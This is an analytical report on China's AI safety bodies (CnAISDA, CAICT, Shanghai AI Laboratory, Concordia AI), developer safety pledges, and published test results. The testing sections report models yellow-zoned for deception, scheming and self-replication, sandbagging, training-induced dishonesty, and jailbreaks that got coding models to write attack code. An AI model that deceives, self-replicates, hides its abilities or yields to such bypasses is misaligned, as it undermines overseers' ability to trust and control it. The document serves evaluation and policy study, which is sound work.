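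CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. (MIRI's memo dates the founding to June 2025, which is when the study by Singer and colleagues came out.) The summit's official programme called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". CnAISDA's website was only in English, and many of its links did not work.

Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, while the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The launch supports the second half of that conclusion, because a body meant to supervise Chinese developers would be very unlikely to open in Paris with a website in English.

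### A name and a founding text in two versions

CnAISDA's English name is the China AI *Safety and Development* Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as the China AI *Development and Safety* Research Network. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted foreigners to notice safety first and Chinese officials development first. The founders may also have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network, though Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA in Paris, called it a "network" in an English article.

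The founders presented a six-point initiative at the launch, also in two languages. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks", but the Chinese version proposes only to "give early warning" (进行预警) of such systems. A government could give a warning without agreeing on how dangerous a model must be to warrant one. Including thresholds in both versions would be a notable step, because the Chinese government's own proposals abroad don't contain any.

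The Chinese version is sometimes stronger than the English. The English proposes expert panels for "risk identification and assessment", while the Chinese asks for an expert group on risk identification and 测试评估, "testing and evaluation". Both versions refer to existential risk and scientific consensus on red lines, which is stronger language than the Third Plenum decision or the five-year plan contains. However, research institutions wrote the initiative and addressed its proposals to the whole world. It shows what well-connected Chinese experts may say in public under a government-supported banner, but it doesn't bind the government.

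The founders also wanted the international community to be able to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models. That is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open-source AI in the same week. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Finding problems lets developers fix them in the next version, but her argument doesn't work for a model that helps people make weapons, because its users can keep the old version.

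### The members and their leading people

CnAISDA's members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Unlike the other members, CCID has done little on AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues guess that it provides administrative support or represents industry's interests.

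Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. At launch, the network's website listed ten experts without their roles and did not list a director.

Yao, who has posts at Tsinghua and leads the Qi Zhi Institute, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about AI escaping human control. At WAIC in 2024 he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. Fu, who runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her in June 2025.

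The website does list Zeng, so he is one of the network's experts even though he runs an institute outside it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also counts Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai among the leaders. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and is known for a "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in step with capability, while Wei represents CAICT. Each of them had influence before CnAISDA existed, so the network may have contributed little to anything they achieve now.

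### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

At the launch, Xue and his colleagues said the government supported CnAISDA, but no official had publicly confirmed it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July, CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC, the conference's first main session explicitly about AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre for innovation at the NDRC, the planning ministry, confirmed the support there, telling the audience that the members had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". CnAISDA also released an updated set of safety pledges by Chinese companies at the plenary.

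Huo's remark makes the mandate more credible but gives no detail about what it covers. CnAISDA describes its task as "representing China" in dialogue with foreign institutes. A government could assign that task without wanting any models tested.

Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. They repeated the finding in AI Frontiers that October and added that CnAISDA still had no website in Chinese. Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs had described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

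CnAISDA was active again at WAIC in 2026. On 18 July, the day after Xi's speech, it organised a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control when AI works on long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's method for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

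The participants also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions. The hosts said CnAISDA would advance research on evaluating frontier models and promote safety standards, work that goes beyond representing China. But the research presented that evening came from CnAISDA's members, and the account mentions no director, staff or budget for CnAISDA itself. Event announcements seldom include such details, so their absence is only weak evidence that nothing had changed since October 2025.

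In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the organisation that became WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. So far, though, WAICO brings governments together, while CnAISDA gives Chinese scientists a way to meet their counterparts from countries with frontier developers.

### Standing with foreign institutes

Foreigners accept CnAISDA as the body to talk to. Since August 2025, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* has carried a note calling CnAISDA China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes. Members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, the Netherlands and India attended the July 2026 meeting, as did science officials from foreign embassies.

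Attending a meeting involves much less cooperation than testing models together, and the Tsinghua account mentions no joint test with a foreign institute. It refers to strengthening exchanges with foreign institutes, not to membership in their international network. The most practical cooperation has been through other channels. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, but this required no agreement because Inspect is free to download.

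American law makes it harder to cooperate with BAAI, one of CnAISDA's main laboratories. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, so American organisations need a licence to supply it with goods or technology. The department usually lists organisations for ties to foreign military activity. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but in AI it is unclear when conversation becomes technology transfer. An American scientist who explained to BAAI how to detect a model's hidden abilities might be sharing safety advice, a controlled technology, or both. Many would rather avoid BAAI than seek legal advice, and CnAISDA can't easily organise technical work with Americans if BAAI has to be left out.

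### The bodies that can test models

Paul Triolo, in his part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's AI safety institute was. He thinks the Chinese government is spreading the work across specialised bodies, as it has done with semiconductors and biotechnology. Bodies in Shanghai build the testing tools, and bodies in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The table applies the three tests to the main bodies.

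| Body | Mandate | Own staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad, with government support | None found by October 2025 | Only through its members |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Its own models and those others have released |
| CAICT | Research institute under the industry ministry | Yes | Models that companies submit |
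| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Yes | Its own models and some others |
| Beijing-AISI | Serves the city of Beijing | Has its own scientists | Appears to test Chinese models |
| Concordia AI | None from the state | Yes | Tests models independently |

Concordia AI is a social enterprise, though it publishes so much about Chinese policy that it is easy to mistake for a state institute. Brian Tse founded it and still runs it, according to Sixth Tone. In July 2026 it launched the second version of a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, according to its newsletter. It also wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its newsletter is one of the best sources in English on China's safety bodies, but Concordia AI works with some of the organisations it covers.

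The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to the British institute in technical skill. It trains large models itself, so its researchers know how to examine a model's internal workings, which outsiders who can only send prompts can't do. Building models also gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, since a company might not want to show an unreleased model to a rival developer. Britain's institute doesn't have this problem because it doesn't sell or release frontier models.

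CAICT has a different advantage, which is that it sits under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it invites companies to register for its safety assessments. Companies that want to please the ministry have a reason to accept, but those that expect a bad result can decline, so CAICT might never assess the most dangerous model.

The two bodies also help write standards. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou chairs a standards working group, apparently the one on AI safety at TC260, and Wei is one of its vice-chairs, alongside officials from research bodies that serve the police and the cybersecurity authorities. This gives Zhou and Wei a more definite role in domestic policy than CnAISDA has publicly received.

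Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can require a rival to submit a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve one. The British and American institutes can't compel developers either, so lacking that power doesn't by itself make China's arrangement weaker. If the CAC made its filing process depend on tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, China would have a stronger system of testing before release than Britain or the United States, whether or not either body was called an AI safety institute.

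## What Chinese developers promised and what tests show

No Chinese rule requires developers to test for catastrophic risk, but most large developers have promised to test their models for safety before release. Three Chinese organisations have also run their own tests for dangerous abilities. These tests are more informative than the promises, which are hard to check from outside, but none of the testers can stop a release.

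### Seventeen signatures

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT, the ministry's research institute, is its secretariat. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax, ByteDance's cloud business and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list.

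The companies made six promises: to put a named leader and a team in charge of safety, have experts attack each model before its release or update, protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about a model's limits and risks, and research frontier safety. The promise on testing is at level 3 on the commitment scale, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer of a newly released model kept it. It specifies who will act and when, as a level 4 promise would, but companies don't have to publish their results, and the text sets no pass mark. Companies are supposed to concentrate on performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and the text doesn't mention weapons.

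The Chinese text resembles the promises that 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that some of the wording is identical and concluded that the Seoul promises probably inspired the Chinese version. Both groups promised to test their own models by simulating attacks, disclose limitations and make somebody responsible for safety.

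The Seoul signatories also promised to set red lines for dangerous abilities and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. The Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic" risk baselines, which each company can choose for itself. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it would not overregulate AI. The Chinese commitments cover data security more fully than the Seoul ones, and they include safety measures for releasing open models.

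In 2019 and 2020 the alliance's working groups drafted recommendations and a joint pledge that, according to Singer, became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 promises could also lead to regulation, although two years later they had not produced a binding rule on frontier risk.

### The renewal of July 2025

CnAISDA released an updated version at WAIC in July 2025. The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth now covers assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk scenarios. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a possible nod to preventing catastrophic misuse". The update also adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation.

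The same revision removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which the companies had promised in 2024 to assess in AI agents and robots. That was the only promise that came close to addressing loss of control. The cybersecurity site Secrss reprinted the 2025 text from CAICT in Chinese and English.

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, but this may mean little. The text was launched in the name of CnAISDA's members and lists no company signatures. Concordia AI described five new companies as joining the original 17, so DeepSeek may not have needed to sign again. The five were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which are better known for phones, telecoms equipment and security software than for frontier models.

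In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of promises on the safety of AI agents, which the alliance also organised.

### What the companies have done

CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were keeping their promises in March 2025 and put summaries of 43 practices online that July. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little detail about any one company. CAICT has said it will also use "testing and verification" (测试验证) to get companies to carry out their promises.

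The Seoul promises are easier to check because signatories had to publish a safety framework. In October 2025 AI Frontiers wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. However, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, lists Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, names twelve developers with such policies, and none is Chinese. METR may have compiled its list before Z.ai published its framework, or may not have considered the framework detailed enough.

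The table adds what Zhang and colleagues, Concordia AI and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) report about individual companies.

| Company | Promises signed | Known conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Seoul; December 2024 | Disclosed more about its risk assessments in 2025; released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | Reportedly tested for hacking and self-replication, without publishing the results |
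| Alibaba | December 2024 | Did not answer a 2026 survey on its safety practices |
| ByteDance | December 2024, through its cloud business | Set up a new safety department in 2026 |
| Moonshot | Neither, as of July 2025 | Removed cyberattack material from a model's training data in 2026 |

The survey is part of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July 2026. DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France did not answer it either. The reviewers relied largely on public information, so they could not easily tell a company that tests in private from one that doesn't test at all. This may have affected DeepSeek, which reportedly ran the right kinds of test but kept the results to itself. Even when Z.ai and xAI shared more about their assessments, reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index Report*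 (2025) still found that companies neglected important risks and that external reviews were "far from independent".

Moonshot's decision is the easiest to measure. Removing the cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

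Filtering the training data makes particular sense for Moonshot because it releases its models' weights. Users can retrain an open model to stop refusing requests, but it is harder to add knowledge the model never learned. A determined group could still collect hacking material and train the model on it. Moonshot did accept a lower score on a test that some customers care about, which is better evidence of its commitment to safety than signing a pledge. But it may have been trying to satisfy the government, since the release came a week after China proposed export controls on AI models and after months of private meetings between officials and developers.

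Z.ai's staged release could matter more if other developers copy it. A developer that gives a model to a small group first can look for misuse while it can still withdraw the model. With an open model, it loses that option once the weights are public. The staged release would be a real safeguard if Z.ai were willing to withhold the weights after a bad result, but if it had set the dates in advance, the stages would mainly give it time to fix faults.

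ByteDance's new department may belatedly fulfill the first promise its cloud business made in 2024, or it may add to an existing team. Its value depends on whether it can delay a launch. A department that mostly handles content complaints would satisfy the wording of the promise but do little about frontier risk.

### Yellow lines, red lines and zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written down the kind of thresholds that the Chinese companies left out of their promises. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2025, takes a developer through six stages:

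1. Identify the ways in which a model could cause severe harm.
2. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk.
3. Analyse the model before development, before release and after release.
4. Compare the results with the thresholds.
5. Reduce the risks.
6. Decide who inside and outside the company oversees the process.

A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. A yellow line is an early warning based on a specific scenario that could lead to such an outcome. To build the scenarios, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it enables them to do. For example, the same knowledge of viruses is more dangerous in a model that a trained biologist can download and alter than in a filtered chatbot for schoolchildren.

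The lines divide models into three zones. A developer may release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, for example to approved users only. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk has come down. The framework is voluntary and is meant as an example for developers to follow.

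The yellow zone is a problem for open models, which most leading Chinese developers release. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot limit who uses the model, watch for abuse or force users to install a fix. Concordia AI and Z.ai addressed this in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) proposes that a developer planning to publish weights should respond to lower levels of dangerous ability than one that keeps its model on its own servers. It adds a fourth consideration, how well society could withstand the harm.

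Tse and colleagues keep the laboratory's red lines on loss of control. They do not count it among the risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence for this, but they promise to revisit the question if evidence appears. There is at least a theoretical reason for concern, since a developer can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers but not copies on other people's. Still, a leading Chinese developer of open models helped write a document that calls their risks "irreversible".

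### What the laboratory found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first test results along with the framework. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models in seven areas. In the hacking tests, for instance, a model had to break into a server and find hidden text. In the self-replication tests, an agent had to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

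| Area | Result, July 2025 | Updated in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | All green | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most possibly yellow | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
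| Collusion between agents | No zone given | No |

No model reached the red zone, but this offers limited reassurance because red lines describe outcomes in the world, and a laboratory test can only measure an ability that might contribute to one. The researchers acknowledged this limit for biology and chemistry, where they could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone and said they would need to study the threats more closely to go further. They also found that newer models scored worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion.

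The second round, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 newer models. It expanded the test of autonomous hacking to 32 simulated environments and tested remedies as well as dangers. One training method reduced how far a model's opinions shifted under manipulation by up to 62 per cent. More worryingly, a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects if only 1 to 5 per cent of its training examples were flawed. Telling agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up while working.

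Liu and colleagues also reported that models solved easy and moderately hard hacking puzzles but consistently failed ones that required long planning. That result covers models released by the end of January 2026, and it was soon out of date. By July, agents built on OpenAI's models had hacked a real company. A tester that examines models after release and publishes about every six months will often describe models that developers have already replaced.

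Eight of the 18 models in the first round were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The second round also had eight Chinese models, from six developers, but none from DeepSeek. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which ran the tests, trains large models of its own but included none of them in either round. It may have left them out to avoid grading itself, but the omission means that one of China's state-backed developers was not tested alongside its competitors.

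### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to track such changes continuously. It scores models in four fields: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its Risk Index combines how capable a model is in a field with how well its safeguards work. A model's index can therefore rise because the model has learned more about pathogens, refuses fewer harmful requests, or both.

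The first results, from the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index in each field had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures follow the riskiest model at each point, so they don't show that the average model became more dangerous. The American GPT and Claude models had consistently low scores, while DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in hacking risk and then improved.

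In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that misuse safeguards had improved in the first quarter of the year while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Chinese developers have an obvious reason to work on misuse safeguards, because they already train chatbots to refuse forbidden requests to pass the CAC's filing process, and the same methods can teach a model to refuse a request for malware. The filing process gives them no similar reason to work on loss of control. But Concordia's platform also covers foreign models, and developers everywhere find loss of control the harder problem, so the filing process may not fully explain the difference.

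When the second version of the platform launched at WAIC on 19 July 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold", after earlier increases of no more than 50 per cent in a year. It also reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, though this did not oblige anyone to act. Some of the rise may come from changes in the tests, since it coincided with the new version, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because models improved so quickly that year.

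### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT has come closest to checking whether signatories' models are safe. In November 2025 it published test results for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three companies that had signed the promises eleven months earlier. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

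In the tests, people without expertise got a model to write working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. Asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted in 53.7 per cent of cases. The results show that the companies' promise to test guarantees little, because a company can find a weakness and release the model anyway. For the same reason, they don't prove that the companies broke the promise.

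CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority when it ranked dangers by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It did so because it considered loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still recommended long-term monitoring. Concordia AI was surprised that the accompanying report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about such misuse at WAIC four months earlier.

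CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, was designed to correct much of this by adding tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and the first results were for agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI could not determine when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

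### Who runs the tests, and what follows a bad result

The published results of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT show little sign of favouring Chinese models, although the state backs both institutions. CAICT rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models medium or high risk, and the laboratory assessed Chinese and foreign models on the same scale. Concordia AI wrote its open-model framework with a Chinese developer, but it has also published figures in which American models were the safest. The findings unfavourable to Chinese models are easier to believe because they come from Chinese organisations with ties to the state or to developers.

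CAICT recruits companies to join the safety promises and also tests their models. This conflict of interest is more likely to affect what it publishes than how it tests. Companies would have less reason to cooperate if CAICT exposed them, and it has usually published its results without naming the models. When it reported that two coding models were high risk, customers could not tell which models to avoid, and the developers lost no business. CAICT would lose some goodwill by naming models, but doing so would give companies a commercial reason to improve without any new law.

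All three testers have mostly published results for models that were already available. These results can reveal common weaknesses and show whether safeguards are improving, but they come too late to keep a dangerous open model out of circulation. A low score is also inconclusive, because a model may hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging, and the laboratory's deception tests check for it.

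Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own thresholds. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require such frameworks too, along with tests for catastrophic risk. Until they do, a Chinese developer whose model lands in the red zone can release it despite the laboratory's advice to suspend it.

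## How safety institutes gain and lose influence

A safety institute has influence if government policy would have been different without it. The difference can be small, such as a rule coming a year earlier or officials naming a danger they would otherwise have left out. An institute can also have influence by stopping a change, such as a plan to weaken a test, but outsiders seldom hear about that.

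Nobody can observe what Chinese policy would have been without CnAISDA, so its influence is hard to measure. Access to senior officials is easier to observe, but it doesn't prove influence. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI, CnAISDA's Andrew Yao attended a meeting between the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. There is no sign that Chen did anything differently afterwards.

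Visibility is even weaker evidence of influence. The day after Xi's speech in July 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV interviewed Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Wei Kai of CAICT, two leading figures in CnAISDA, for *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). Both praised the speech, but explaining it on television doesn't show that they had shaped it. Neither mentioned loss of control in the remarks that CCTV broadcast.

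Experts can also simply agree with what leaders already want. In 2019, Fu Ying, who later announced CnAISDA in Paris, led work on a set of AI principles that included making AI safe and controllable. Xi had asked for the same thing at a Politburo session the year before.

Yao, Xue and Fu were well connected long before February 2025, so they could have a great deal of influence on Chinese policy even if CnAISDA has none.

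### How advice reaches officials

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as one of the main sources of policy ideas for Chinese leaders. Xue advises the State Council and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which also includes Zeng Yi. In 2021, more than three years before CnAISDA existed, the committee called for AI to stay under human control. This is the best-documented case of a future CnAISDA expert getting a safety idea into a government-backed text.

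Developers also have access to the leadership. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's release of its R1 model in January 2025. Advisers who want to delay the release of dangerous models therefore compete for the leadership's attention with founders who would lose money from the delay.

A lecture to the Politburo is the most direct route to influence, but very few people are invited to give one. Zheng Nanning, who gave the AI lecture in April 2025, works at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. At WAIC three months later, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" and that rushing AI into use would weaken human oversight. If he told the Politburo the same in April, he may have done more than CnAISDA to bring loss of control to the leadership's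 attention. But the readout doesn't include what he said, and Concordia AI found no earlier public remarks by him on frontier safety. The leadership also chose the subject, so it was already interested.

Drafting standards is less glamorous but probably gives institutes more influence. The CAC guided the work on AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, and the framework's acknowledgements list research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". CAC officials had spent years on content rules and are unlikely to have written the passages on runaway AI without help from specialists. But the acknowledgements don't show who wrote which parts, and the companies had reasons to keep the advice undemanding.

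Test results would give an institute influence if officials changed a decision because of them. For example, the CAC could refuse a filing because the Shanghai AI Laboratory had found that a model helped amateurs make a pathogen. No such case is publicly known.

Contact with foreigners can change official wording as well. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control, which warned that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent". It mentioned a workshop on the subject that China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues contain no such warning about AI. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have included the warning to draw attention to China's part in the workshop. If so, the workshop led a central government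 document to mention a frontier risk that it would otherwise have omitted.

Foreign recognition can also raise an institute's standing at home, because a ministry that wants to know what the British institute has learned about testing needs someone the British will talk to. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to have most of its effect this way, by giving its members and their experts more political capital. This standing depends on continued foreign interest. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at the US institute, had not engaged seriously with China's safety community by mid-2026.

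### Carnegie's test at two conferences

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the July WAIC an "early litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence at home. They planned to judge this by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. They saw Xi's remarks at the April study session as a sign that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership, but wrote that whether the network could change domestic policy remained "definitively unanswered".

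Written out as an argument, the test has three premises:

1. Top leaders engage seriously with frontier risk at WAIC.
2. Concrete commitments follow.
3. Neither would be likely if CnAISDA had little influence.

If all three premises are true, CnAISDA probably has influence. Singer and colleagues did not state the third, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They claimed only that the conference would shed light on the question.

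| Premise | WAIC 2025 | WAIC 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders engage | Barely; Li largely repeated his 2024 message | Yes; Xi named loss of control |
| Commitments follow | Hardly; a plan with no government body to carry it out | Partly; the NDRC pledged monitoring systems, with no operator or date |
| Unlikely without CnAISDA | Not tested | Doubtful |

CnAISDA did well at the 2025 conference. It organised the first main session on AI safety, where Huo Fupeng of the NDRC, the planning ministry, confirmed the government's support. But by Concordia AI's count, the number of forums on AI safety and governance across the whole programme rose only from 15 the year before to 16, and the official account of the ministers' meeting gave safety little emphasis. The most specific result was the revised set of promises from AI developers, but the test was about leaders.

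CnAISDA therefore failed the test in 2025. The failure doesn't show that it lacked influence, because the network was only five months old and the government never published Li's full speech. Experts might also have influence through drafting committees that isn't visible at a conference.

In 2026 the first premise was clearly true. The second was half true, because the NDRC's pledge two weeks later named systems that outsiders could look for but set no deadline for them. Whether this is evidence about CnAISDA depends on the third premise, and what Xi said has at least three other explanations.

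### Older wording, diplomacy and Mythos

Much of the official language is older than CnAISDA. China's ambassador to the UN used the phrase 风险预警, "risk warning", in July 2023, and TC260 wrote about loss of control in its first framework, five months before CnAISDA's launch in Paris. In its founding text of February 2025, CnAISDA called for 预警, "early warning", of AI systems that could cause catastrophe. Ten weeks later Xi used the same word when he told the Politburo to build systems for risk warning, but this is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence because the ambassador had already used it.

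The age of the wording is evidence against CnAISDA's influence on it, but not necessarily against the influence of its experts, some of whom were advising the government when the older texts appeared. Xi also began using "loss of control" in his speeches later than "human control" or "risk warning". In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati traced Xi's first warning about loss of control to a Politburo session on future technologies in January 2026, almost a year after CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

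Diplomacy alone could explain the speech, even if safety experts had no influence on it. Xi was presenting WAICO to foreign leaders and needed to sound responsible, which also helps Chinese developers sell their models abroad. Diplomacy explains the January session less well, because Xi was speaking to Chinese officials.

The third explanation is Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that he noticed more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure at WAIC in July (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*). Mythos probably explains much of the official attention to hacking. But it can't explain Xi's warning, which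 came earlier, in January, and an AI system that hacks well for its users is a different problem from one that escapes their control.

A shock can also increase experts' influence, because leaders who want a response to an alarming model are more likely to choose one that somebody has already prepared. In that case, CnAISDA would have influenced policy even though officials would not have acted without Mythos. Showing this would require a CnAISDA proposal that officials ignored before the shock and adopted after it.

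The speech is therefore weak evidence that CnAISDA is influential. Suppose Xi would have mentioned loss of control with a probability of 0.7 if the network was influential and 0.5 if it was not. Someone who started at even odds should put the chance that it is influential at 58 per cent. These figures are invented, but the 0.5 can't be much lower, because so many other things were pushing Xi to mention loss of control.

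A more distinctive idea would be better evidence, because officials would be less likely to arrive at it by themselves. There are several candidates:

- CnAISDA's English founding text asks for early warning thresholds for catastrophic risk.
- The legal scholar Zhou Hui wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that pose extreme risks.
- An expert report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposes emergency procedures for stopping dangerous experiments and withdrawing models.

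None of these had appeared in a Party decision, a five-year plan or a binding rule by early December 2026. If a draft AI law includes one, its supporters will have a much stronger claim to influence than Xi's speech gives them.

### Friends in office and a low-ranked risk

CnAISDA's members have gained some useful positions. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT hold leading posts in a standards working group, where they can propose tests and argue for them in detail. Huo may also have become more useful to CnAISDA. In 2025 he ran a research centre under the NDRC and praised Zhou's "45-degree law" on stage. By July 2026 CCTV was introducing him as director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. If that title is right, an official who publicly vouched for CnAISDA now runs a department in the ministry that coordinates AI policy.

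A supportive official makes it easier for a network to gain influence, but the government may support the network because it is useful abroad and then ignore its advice at home. Huo's 2025 confirmation fits that explanation, since he gave it to an international audience and called for more international cooperation.

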